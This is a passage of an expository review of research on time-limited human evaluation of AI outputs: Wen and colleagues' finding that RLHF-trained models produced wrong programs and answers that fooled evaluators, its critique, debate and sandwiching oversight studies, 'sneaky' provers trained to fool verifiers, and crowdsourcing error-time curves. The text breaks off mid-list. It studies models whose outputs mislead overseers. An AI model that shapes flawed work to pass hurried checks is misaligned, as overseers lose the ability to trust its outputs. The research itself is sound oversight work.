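One example from Wen and colleagues is a program for a text editor. The input is a line of letters, underscores and parentheses, with underscores separating the words. The program must report the length of the longest word outside parentheses and the number of words inside them. The trained model's program passed all four of the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was 100% sure it was correct, but the program passed only 26.8% of the real tests.

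The program counts letters until it reaches an underscore or a parenthesis. It treats the word it has just read as outside the parentheses if the mark is an underscore, and as inside if the mark is a parenthesis, whether opening or closing. It ignores a word at the end of the line because no mark follows it. These invented inputs show when this method works.

| Line | Correct answer | Program's answer |
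|---|---|---|
| `red_(blue)_` | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| `green_red_(blue)_` | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| `red(blue)_` | 3 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| `red_(blue_pink)_` | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| `red_green` | 5 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| `green_red(blue_pink)_` | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |

The program handles the first two inputs, which are the kind that come to mind first. It fails when a word touches an opening parenthesis from outside, when one pair of parentheses contains two words, or when the longest word ends the line. The last input contains the first two of these situations, but the program still gives the right answer because it wrongly counts "red" as inside and wrongly leaves out "blue", and the two errors cancel out. Even an evaluator who thought of a more demanding test could therefore have been reassured that the program was correct. The code contains a clue to the problem, since it checks after each underscore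 whether it is inside parentheses and then does the same thing either way.

If the evaluator had drawn four tests at random from the real set, the program would have passed all four only about once in 200 tries. The evaluator's tests must have been much easier than the real ones, unless the program passed them by an unlikely chance. Another wrong program, about when to fit winter tyres, passed three evaluator tests and 44.7% of the real ones. It would have passed three randomly chosen real tests about 9% of the time. Wen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. But they suggest that another ten minutes of writing similar tests would have achieved little. The evaluator needed a different kind of test, and a longer limit helps only if people use the extra time to write one.

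### An illustration: fifteen minutes instead of ten

The exponential search formula gives a rough idea of how much extra time would have made up for the harder faults. Suppose that evaluators accept a wrong program only when they have failed to find its fault, and that they are equally likely to find it in every minute of looking. Before training, they missed 29.6% of faults in an average of 9.0 minutes, so exp(−9.0*r*) = 0.296 and *r* is 0.135 per minute. After training, they missed 47.9% in an average of 9.3 minutes, so *r* is 0.079. To bring the miss rate on the trained model's programs back down to 29.6%, they would need

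*t* = −ln(0.296) / 0.079 ≈ 15 minutes.

This is an illustration, not a finding, because nobody in the experiment had 15 minutes. The answer depends on how people search and whether they can recognise every fault. Each assumption below fits the observed 47.9% exactly.

| Assumption about the trained model's programs | Minutes needed to miss only 29.6% |
|---|---|
| Evaluators work through each program once, in order | 13 |
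| Evaluators search without memory and can find every fault | 15 |
| As above, but they would never recognise 20% of faults | 19 |
| As above, but they would never recognise 30% of faults | No amount of time is enough |

The recorded times suggest that the simple version is wrong in at least one way. If half the programs were wrong, and evaluators stopped as soon as they found a fault but otherwise used all ten minutes, these miss rates would imply average times of about 7.9 minutes before training and 8.5 after. The recorded averages were 9.0 and 9.3. Perhaps evaluators kept checking after they found a fault, or spent time writing down their reasons.

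The formula does predict that people will spend longer when faults are harder to find, because they reach the time limit more often. Wen and colleagues interpret the extra 18 seconds and the slightly more numerous and varied tests as a sign that evaluators tried harder on the trained model's programs. They may have tried harder, but the same people working at the same pace would also have produced this pattern.

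The formula fits the questions less well because it assumes that evaluators who find nothing wrong with an output will accept it. When they are choosing between two answers, they can just as easily guess the other one.

### Flaws in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and repeated part of the training. They agree that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment left the model with little else to learn.

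During training on the questions, the code cut each story to its first 480 or so tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still had enough information to settle the question, and about 86–88% did not. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could not check answers against the text and could only reward arguments that sounded right. When the critics repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

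The critics then repeated the run that used general preferences, but gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. To fit it in, they had to switch to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and they also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. Access to the story therefore seems to explain most of the improvement. Either the newer model or the new instructions were enough to prevent the original decline of less than two points, but the critics did not test which.

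The original team replied that they had deliberately included flaws in the rewards to imitate flawed supervision, and that they had not asked the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so during training. They said that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do it. They withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer.

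That last point is reasonable, but having three minutes with a story is different from never seeing it. The evaluators could look up a quotation, while the reward model could not. The paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning these choices. The critics' case is strong on the questions, because the experiment provides little evidence about what RLHF does when a model can see the text it is answering questions about.

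The case is weaker for the programs. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are harder to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not repeat the training on programs or the run that used the reward model trained on verdicts.

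The critics also did not repeat the human study, and their criticisms mostly do not undermine its findings. The evaluators had the whole passage, even though the model did not. Regardless of how the outputs were produced, screened and paid people accepted 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers with a three-minute limit and 48% of the wrong programs with a ten-minute limit. Different wrong outputs for the same problems also fooled the evaluators at very different rates under the same limit.

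We no longer know how often ordinary training produces outputs like these. A model that had seen the whole story might invent less evidence and quote more, which could make its wrong answers easier or harder to catch. It would also give fewer wrong answers. If accuracy rose from 50% to 72% and evaluators still accepted 70% of wrong answers, the wrong answers they accepted would fall from 35% of all answers to about 20%.

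### Time, skill and the outputs themselves

We cannot tell from these results how many of the errors came from the time limit, because everyone who judged programs had ten minutes and everyone who judged answers had three. The lower false positive rate on programs may not be due to the longer limit, since the two tasks also had different evaluators, models, pay and ways of checking. The limits constrained the evaluators, but we do not know whether they would have used more time well.

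The search formula shows the difficulty, because *r* and *t* appear in it only as a product. Halving the time has the same effect on the miss rate as hiring evaluators who find faults half as fast, or giving the same evaluators programs whose faults take twice as long to find. Comparing outputs from before and after training holds the time and the evaluators fixed, so it can show that the outputs matter, but not whether the time or the evaluators do. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of differing ability, and all ten of their programmers were experienced in Python. Competition programmers might have caught in ten minutes what these evaluators would have needed twenty to find, or thought of tests that these evaluators would never have tried.

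To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign the same kinds of programs to different time limits. Two of the assumptions in the illustration give exactly the same miss rate after about nine minutes of checking the trained model's programs, but very different rates after thirty minutes. By then, evaluators should miss about 9% of the faults if they can find every fault eventually, but about 31% if they would never recognise 30% of them. A hundred wrong programs would be enough to tell which assumption fits better. Checking them would take up to 50 hours of evaluators' time, and the correct programs that would have to be mixed in would take up to another 50 hours.

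## Short limits in reading and mathematics experiments

A time limit can imitate a busy evaluator, as in the ten-minute experiment. Researchers also use short limits to keep evaluators less informed than they could be. They do this to study how people could supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task, a problem called *scalable oversight*. When this work began, there were few such systems to test, so researchers put the evaluators at a disadvantage instead. Someone with a minute or two to read a long story can't be sure of the answer to a question about it, much as a layperson can't be sure whether a chemist is right.

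*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls the general plan sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the researchers use the experts' answers only afterwards, to score the participants' answers.

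### Questions picked to defeat a quick skim

Many of these experiments took their questions from QuALITY. Its creators wanted questions that require an understanding of the whole text, because a question that a keyword search can answer is a poor test of a model's reading. To find such questions, they had five people try each one under the 45-second limit. These people could study the question and its four answers for as long as they liked before the article appeared and the clock started. A question went into the hard subset if most of the five answered wrongly and people who had read the whole article agreed on its answer. The question's writer then earned a $1.20 bonus. The hard subset has 3,360 of the 6,737 questions.

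Readers limited to 45 seconds answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, although the limit stayed the same and the writers earned money for stumping them. Pang and colleagues think the readers had found better ways to search. Practised readers therefore learned much more in 45 seconds than beginners did.

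The questions that the filter classed as hard were harder even for people who had read the article. Their majority votes were right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. But the filter was not very good at finding questions that need broad reading. Untimed readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of the article, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. One reason may be that five people are too few to sort questions reliably, since a question that 60% of hurried readers can answer still has a 32% chance of being classed as hard.

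### Ninety seconds with a story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a short time limit to test debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Debate matters most when people cannot readily check an answer because the text is technical or too long to read. The researchers chose long texts for their experiment.

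Fourteen experienced writers stood in for the AI systems. They read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for answers the researchers had assigned to them, half of which were wrong. Each argument came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time an evaluator chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents each time an evaluator chose a wrong one they had defended.

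The evaluators were 194 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had up to 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers, and 30 more seconds to decide if that time ran out. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the quotations and could click on each one to go to its place in the text, and in the full condition they saw the arguments as well.

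The quotations helped, but the arguments did not. The table shows accuracy by how the researchers picked the wrong answer. They chose answers that had fooled QuALITY's hurried readers, answers that its untimed readers had rated the most tempting, or answers that met both conditions.

| How the wrong answer was picked | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
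| It met both conditions | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers found it tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The arguments may have failed because each writer worked alone, so the argument for the right answer never pointed out what was wrong with the other argument. Also, 21 of the 91 evaluators who answered a survey had decided to ignore the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

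Most evaluators answered before the time limit. The median time was 69 seconds with the story only, 54 with quotations and 57 with everything. Two arguments and their quotations could run to about 400 words, which take more than a minute and a half to read at an ordinary speed. When the material was that long, someone who answered in 57 seconds had not read all of it or looked much at the story. The experiment therefore shows little about how arguments affect people who study them carefully.

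### Sixty, ninety or 120 seconds

The same researchers varied the time limit in a pilot, one of the few direct tests of time in this work. A separate group of 55 people evaluated the pilot questions, with five judging each one. In the first round, everyone had 60 seconds. Several people shown the arguments complained that they could not finish reading them, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds on half of the questions in the second round. In the third round, they allowed 120 seconds on half and 90 on the rest.

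The extra time made almost no difference. Accuracy was slightly higher at 90 seconds than at 60 and, if anything, slightly lower at 120 than at 90. Longer limits helped most when people had only the story, perhaps because they used the extra seconds to search it, while the others had already been pointed to the relevant places. Parrish and colleagues concluded that a lack of time to read the arguments was probably not what limited accuracy, and settled on 90 seconds.

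The pilot has some weaknesses as a test of time limits. No round included both 60 and 120 seconds, so comparing those two limits means comparing different rounds. By later rounds, the writers had received feedback on which arguments had worked, and the evaluators had more practice. Comparisons within a round are cleaner, but each covers a difference of only 30 seconds.

In the main study, people with longer average times were no more accurate. This is only weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because slow readers may need the extra time to be as accurate as fast ones.

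The researchers acknowledge that 120 seconds may still be too short, and that people may have rushed as much as they had at 60. They think this is less likely because they would then have expected the effect to vary more from person to person. This explanation seems more plausible than they allow, because a person reading at an average speed can get through about 6% of a typical 4,000-word story in 60 seconds and about 13% in 120, and neither is enough to follow the plot.

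The pay also gave people little reason to use a longer limit. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer. Someone who spent a minute on each question and got 65% right would have earned $24.60 an hour. If spending two minutes per question had raised their accuracy to 80%, they would have earned only $14.10 an hour.

People who read the whole article for QuALITY matched the gold label 91.2% of the time, even with four answers to choose from, so accuracy must rise again somewhere between two minutes and the time it takes to read the article. Most likely, accuracy rises in the first minute, as people find what they can by searching, and then levels off. It rises again once they have read enough to understand the article. An experimenter who fitted the standard curve, which rises only once, to limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds would mistake the plateau for the highest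 accuracy people can reach.

A comparison between studies points the same way. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes for each QuALITY question, and without help from a model they answered 48.6% correctly. Pang and colleagues' readers scored almost the same, 48.2%, with only 45 seconds. The studies differed in participants, pay and question samples, so the similarity may be partly due to chance.

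The 48.6% also leaves out a fifth participant, who scored 89%. Including all five would raise the average to about 57%. Bowman and colleagues excluded this person because the experiment needed people who did worse than the model. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought the participant was an unusually good speed-reader. Reading a typical story in five minutes requires about 800 words a minute, around three times the ordinary speed but within the range of skilled skimming. This reader may already have reached the second rise in accuracy while the other four were still on the plateau.

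### Five minutes and the option to abstain

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) was a follow-up that addressed two weaknesses of the first experiment. Professional writers added a rebuttal to each argument, and the evaluators had five minutes for each judgement instead of 90 seconds.

The researchers based the limit on a pilot with no time limit on reading the arguments. Among the better-performing half of the 32 pilot evaluators, three-quarters finished with the first arguments within 101 seconds. They could then see the story for up to five minutes, and three-quarters used 195 seconds or less. These two times total just under five minutes. The median times were much shorter, at 73 and 117 seconds, so the limit probably did not constrain most people.

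Those 16 better evaluators went on to the main experiment. They judged each question once with the opening material and again after seeing the rebuttals. Evaluators in the condition without arguments saw only the rebuttals' quotations. They all answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made answering worthwhile for evaluators who were at least 60% sure. Evaluators were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said they didn't like to appear indecisive. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that answering paid only for evaluators who were more than 75% sure, and told them that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

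The table gives the results of the second judgement.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reward for abstaining, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak reward for abstaining, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strong reward for abstaining, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong reward for abstaining, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

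Arguments and rebuttals did not help. With the weak reward, they seemed to lower accuracy slightly, though the difference was not statistically significant, and people who saw them were more often confidently wrong.

The stronger reward tripled abstentions among people who saw arguments. Their wrong answers fell by 7.4 percentage points and their correct ones by 7.5, so the answers they gave up were about as accurate as coin tosses. Apparently, these evaluators had some idea of when they were guessing but needed an incentive to abstain. People who saw no arguments did worse, giving up about two correct answers for each wrong one they avoided. The two reward schemes ran at different times, so practice may explain part of the change.

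The few extra points over the 90-second study may not be due to the longer limit, because the researchers had selected these evaluators for accuracy and let them abstain. The results for evaluators who saw no arguments under the weak reward are a better clue. They were right 74.8% of the time at both the first and second judgements, although they received new quotations and up to five more minutes in between. This fits a long flat stretch in the curve, though they may not have used the extra minutes.

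### Forty-five seconds per maths solution

The reading experiments can't show what happens when an evaluator has time to read everything but not to think it through. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, came closer to testing this by giving people 45 seconds to judge each worked solution to a grade-school maths problem. Most adults can solve these problems given a few minutes, so the limit simulated a lack of ability rather than a lack of information. The researchers told evaluators that they might not have time to read everything and that this was deliberate, and did not let them use scratch paper or a calculator.

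The problem in the researchers' sample task is to find the total weight of a container holding a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird, given how their weights compare. The problem and solution contain about 240 words and a long chain of sums, and take about a minute to read at an ordinary speed. The solution is correct but includes the statement that the pink frog is a green toad. An evaluator has to decide within seconds whether that is a mathematical mistake or only bad wording.

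In the main human experiment, 75 evaluators each worked for at most four hours, and together they made 15,983 judgements. The researchers dropped four people whose accuracy was no better than chance. They showed everyone a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. They also left out problems that a model always solved or always failed, which made up about a third of the total.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to reach correct final answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem several times in different ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Before this training, evaluators could reliably tell good solutions from bad. As training continued, they became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

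In the programming experiment, by contrast, Wen and colleagues' models trained on gold labels stayed fairly easy to judge. Rewarding correct answers does not always make outputs harder to check, although such a reward does nothing to keep them readable.

The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that could be checked. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the larger model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. The prover earned reward when the verifier rated its solution as correct, but the solution had to be actually correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. They retrained the verifier on the results and repeated the process for several rounds.

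Over successive rounds, evaluators became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often, though not as often as those from the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Grade-school problems no longer challenge leading models, so the size of the loss in 2024 is mainly of historical interest. The finding about evaluators is more likely to remain relevant because it concerns how the same kind of people judged differently written solutions under the same time limit.

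The result depends on the time limit. With enough time, an adult with a pencil could ignore an unintelligible solution, solve the problem and compare the answers, but evaluators had only 45 seconds, so they had to follow the solution they were given. The experiment therefore measures how easily people can check solutions in a hurry, and the loss of accuracy might be much smaller with five minutes.

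The scoring may also have exaggerated the loss. Participants were instructed to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the study's gold label depended only on the final answer. Someone who rejected a solution with invalid reasoning but a correct final answer would have followed the instructions and still been marked wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran an earlier campaign that they call potentially flawed. Ten evaluators had one minute per solution and, over about a month, judged solutions in order of training round, from earliest to latest. Any change between rounds could therefore come from practice or fatigue. This campaign is the only source for one of the paper's main claims, that people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. Practice should have made the evaluators better, so the decline may be real, but fatigue could also explain it.

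The one-minute and 45-second results cannot serve as a test of time, because the campaigns also used different people, solutions and schedules.

### Does a hurried person fail like a non-expert?

All these experiments assume that a hurried person can stand in for someone who lacks the ability or knowledge to check an answer. Researchers often treat the two as interchangeable. For example, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes its weak human supervisor as someone with limited mental bandwidth or too little expertise in software development.

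A time limit can stand in for a lack of knowledge because a person who hasn't had time to find a fact is missing it just as surely as one who never learned it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, makes a similar point, that someone short of time may in effect see only part of the information in front of them. Researchers can also easily lengthen a limit by a minute, but they can't remove knowledge an evaluator already has. Other researchers have instead hidden the text from evaluators altogether, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but then evaluators can check only what someone chooses to quote to them.

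The survey also gives a reason for doubt. It considers mistakes from limited time and care tractable, but considers people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks fundamental because it persists even with plenty of time. It cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In the search model, a hurried expert has a small *t*, while a non-expert has a low *r* or a high *u*, so only the hurried expert is sure to improve quickly with more time.

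Bowman and colleagues used both stand-ins in one study, which allows a rough comparison. Four people answered QuALITY questions, with five minutes for each question. Another four answered exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects, with no time limit. Each group answered 100 questions alone and another 100 with help from a chatbot that was right less than 60% of the time when asked directly. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident people were and how often they were right. The group vote gives more weight to confident answers.

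| | Hurried readers | Unhurried non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Average confidence alone | 38% | 54% |
| Calibration error alone | 17 | 6 |
| Accuracy of group vote alone | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy with chatbot | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Average confidence with chatbot | 75% | 80% |
| Calibration error with chatbot | 7 | 12 |
| Accuracy of group vote with chatbot | 86.0% | 78.0% |

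The substitution looks good on accuracy with the chatbot, since the hurried readers and the non-experts scored within two points of each other, but it looks worse on confidence. Without the chatbot, the hurried readers were right more often than they expected, presumably because they knew how little of the story they had read. The chatbot made their confidence more realistic. The non-experts judged their own knowledge fairly well without the chatbot but became somewhat overconfident with it.

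The groups' methods explain some of this. The hurried readers searched the story for a quotation they had asked the chatbot to provide, or for a distinctive word from its answer. They could catch an invented detail in seconds. The non-experts had no text to search. They asked the same question in several ways and looked for inconsistencies, which won't expose an error that the chatbot makes every time.

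The group votes are harder to explain. Without the chatbot, voting added about 1 point for the hurried readers and 9 for the non-experts. Voting should have helped the hurried readers more if they ran out of time in different places and so made different mistakes, while the non-experts shared the same gaps in knowledge. Perhaps people who haven't read a story all fall for the same plausible answer, while non-experts each happen to know different things. With the chatbot the pattern reversed, and voting added 9 points for the hurried readers and 3 for the non-experts. Each comparison had four people and 100 questions, so some of this could be chance, but the results don't support the idea that the groups make mistakes in the same way.

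Later work suggests that the non-experts' results were also less impressive than they look. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that people who had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would partly explain this. But the researchers point out that people could have done well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest, without being able to tell when it was wrong.

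In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues gave non-experts long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. The participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong, whereas more time with a story eventually gives a reader the information they were missing.

Hurried people are sometimes overconfident, like non-experts, rather than cautious. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people check answers from a web-browsing AI agent, with a soft deadline of five minutes. A new display of the agent's work helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent with the new display than with the old one. Across the project, participants who accepted a wrong answer often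 explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The evaluator in Wen and colleagues' text-editor example was also hurried and completely sure of a wrong verdict.

The difference may lie in whether people can see what they have left unchecked. A reader on page two of a 12-page story when time runs out knows that ten pages remain. Someone who has watched a program pass four tests, or read a tidy account of an agent's steps, has no similar reminder of what they haven't checked. If so, a short limit on reading a story simulates a lack of expertise poorly, because readers know they are guessing. A short limit on checking code or an agent's work may simulate it better.

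The choice of stand-in could also affect which methods of supervision seem to work. Debate did not help the hurried readers in either 2022 study, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that it raised the accuracy of non-experts from 41.3% to 57.6% when there was no short time limit or hidden text. However, the debaters in the 2026 study were recent AI models that could respond to each other, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, which left more room for improvement.

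None of these studies compared hurried experts with unhurried non-experts on the same outputs. Researchers could do so by adapting Kirchner and colleagues' design to harder mathematics. They would shorten the mathematicians' time limit until their error rate matched that of unhurried laypeople, then compare which wrong solutions each group accepted and how sure they were. If the two groups accepted mostly different wrong solutions, a model trained on the mathematicians' hurried judgements would learn different ways to get wrong solutions accepted than one trained on the laypeople's.

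## Experiments that vary the time allowed

Most of the experiments so far gave every evaluator the same time limit. To learn how much extra time helps, researchers have to assign different limits, because evaluators who choose to take longer are often judging harder items.

Even when time limits are assigned, results can mislead if the same person works under several limits in turn. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people solve puzzles in five-minute blocks, with a timer on the screen in every other block. Once people had worked with the timer, they kept hurrying in the blocks without it, so those blocks could not serve as an unhurried comparison. The researchers had to run a second experiment in which each person worked either with the timer throughout or without it.

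Few experiments that vary the time allowed use AI outputs. In most of the experiments below, people judged photographs, documents or headlines that had nothing to do with AI. One study of news used false stories written by a language model. Two others were about how people use AI advice, and in another, people wrote essays with a chatbot's help. None of these experiments compared different time limits for checking code or a long AI answer, so they apply to those tasks only by analogy.

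### Measuring an error-time curve

Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, wanted to know how much effort small online jobs take, so that employers could pay fairly for them. They chose ten common jobs, such as labelling a picture or finding a spelling mistake in a sentence. Each worker did five of them, and for each job answered three questions at each of seven time limits, in random order, and some with no limit. When the time ran out, the page stopped accepting input, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong.

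The researchers then plotted the error rate against the time limit and fitted an S-shaped curve, which falls steeply at about the point where the task becomes feasible. In one example, workers had an error rate of 95% with a limit of one second and 10% with a limit of about two and a half seconds.

The researchers compared jobs by the area under each curve. They first rescaled the errors to run from 0 to 1, because guessing at random gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The area is measured in seconds, and a job whose area is one second larger takes about one second longer to do equally well.

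| Job | Area under the curve (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a picture | 1.6 |
| Rate something on a scale | 1.9 |
| Choose a category for a picture | 2.0 |
| Type a label for a picture | 2.9 |
| Find a spelling mistake in a sentence | 3.9 |
| Correct a marked mistake | 4.3 |
| Add two numbers | 4.9 |
| Copy out a phrase | 7.6 |
| Describe a picture | 7.8 |
| Look up an answer online | 11.7 |

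This order closely matched the workers' ranking of the jobs by effort, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The one exception was copying out a phrase, which workers found easier than its area would predict, perhaps because it takes a lot of typing but little thought.

The curves also show that how long workers take without a limit is a poor guide to how long they need. Workers with no limit took 10.9 seconds on average to find a spelling mistake, but a limit of 5.5 seconds was enough to keep errors to 10%. In another comparison, workers with no limit were slightly quicker at choosing a label from a list of 16 than at typing one themselves (6.4 seconds against 6.9). But under time limits, typing a label needed only 4.2 seconds to reach 10% errors, compared with 5.0 for the list.

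The effect of a time limit depends on which parts of the task it covers. In a further study, Cheng and colleagues hid the question when time ran out but gave people unlimited time to answer. People then needed to see a sentence for only 2.2 seconds to find its spelling mistake 90% of the time, so they presumably spent the rest of the 5.5 seconds thinking and responding. An evaluator whose ten minutes include writing an explanation has less than ten minutes to check the program.

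Cheng and colleagues point out that a job that is hard at every limit can have a small area, because the area measures only how much errors change. This is a serious weakness for anyone studying evaluators. In the search model, one evaluator finds every fault eventually and the other never recognises 30% of them, but if their curves are rescaled to run from 1 to 0, both have an area of exactly five minutes. A researcher would also have to report the level at which the errors flatten.

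The researchers' method for jobs with no gold label has a similar problem. It compares each hurried answer with the same person's later, unhurried one. When people sorted pictures into categories, 82% of their half-second answers differed from their unhurried ones, compared with 3% of their five-second answers. The method works when unhurried people are nearly always right, but someone who would accept a faulty program after ten minutes and again after an hour would look perfectly accurate at ten minutes.

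Measuring these curves for small jobs takes only about ten workers and costs around five dollars. The same design would also be feasible for programs. If ten evaluators each judged three programs at each of seven limits from 1 to 30 minutes, which add up to 83 minutes, the study would need at most about 42 hours of evaluator time. But each limit would have only 30 judgements, so the standard error would be up to nine percentage points. That is precise enough to find a steep drop, but not to tell whether the curve has levelled off.

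### Relevance judgements with a limit

People who build search engines often pay online workers to judge which documents are relevant to a query. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, tested how much time these workers need. They report that time limits improved the judgements and that 25 to 30 seconds per document worked best, though the second claim is more convincing than the first.

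Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in detail. Workers in the United States and India read a topic description and then judged eight news documents on a four-level scale from irrelevant to highly relevant. The researchers compared the workers' majority verdicts with trained assessors' labels for the same documents, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

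The first experiment had no time limit. Half of the judgements took 13 seconds or less, and the most accurate took between 5 and 25 seconds. The second experiment used limits of 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds, always in that order, and the document disappeared when the time ran out. Three seconds was generally too short, although the workers had had the most practice by then. The third experiment reused the documents from the first, with a limit of 15 or 30 seconds. In the fourth, workers saw each document for a fixed time between 6 and 50 seconds and could not move on early.

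| Time per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 25 seconds | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

An ordinary limit hardly changed this measure. The clear improvement came from the fixed times. A fixed 30 seconds is more than double what the typical worker took without a limit, so it did not shorten the time for most people.

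Maddalena suggests that too much time invites distraction and attracts lazy workers, which may explain why the slowest judgements in the first experiment were poor. But fixed times also stop people from rushing, and a quarter of the judgements made without a time limit took less than about six seconds. For the US workers, at least, the rise from 0.47 with "up to 30 seconds" to 0.61 with "exactly 30 seconds" suggests that the minimum helped more than the maximum.

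Even that jump may be partly chance, because the first experiment used only 40 documents. At that sample size, a kappa of about 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The peak also depends on which gold labels are used. The US workers scored 0.35 with exactly 30 seconds and 0.41 with 13.7 when judged against an older set of yes-or-no labels for the same documents. The two sets of labels agreed at only 0.55 to 0.77, depending on how the researchers compared them, so some of the workers' "errors" were disagreements about what counts as relevant, which more time would not settle.

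The researchers also used the fourth experiment to test whether many quick judgements are better than a few slow ones. They allotted 150 seconds of judging time to each document and divided it equally among between 3 and 25 people. US workers scored 0.54 with 25 people at 6 seconds each, 0.61 with five at 30 seconds and 0.48 with three at 50 seconds. These differences are not large, considering that one arrangement gave each person eight times as long as another. When three people judged each document whatever the display time, accuracy rose with display time up to about 30 seconds and then levelled off.

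Researchers at the University of Waterloo gave 60 people 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge whether a document was relevant, showing them either the full document or a short excerpt. The excerpt was the paragraph that an algorithm had chosen as most likely to be relevant. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* reports that neither shorter limits nor excerpts significantly reduced the quality of the judgements, and that people liked excerpts with a 60-second limit best. Rahbariasl's thesis on the same design, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, reports that in most cases people did better with excerpts than with full documents.

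An average reader gets through about 60 words in 15 seconds, so people with full documents cannot have read them in full. They didn't need to, because one paragraph about the topic is usually enough to make a document relevant. Excerpts help because people don't have to search for that paragraph. Excerpts would be a poor way to check a program or an argument, because the algorithm may leave out the faulty part if it looks unimportant.

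### A tenth of a second per picture

If people's errors don't all fall on the same items, researchers can allow more errors and correct them afterwards. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, took this to an extreme by showing each picture for a tenth of a second. Their method could be used, for example, to find all the pictures of dogs in a large collection.

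1. A worker watches a stream of 100 pictures and presses the space bar on seeing a dog. The instructions say that everyone will miss some.
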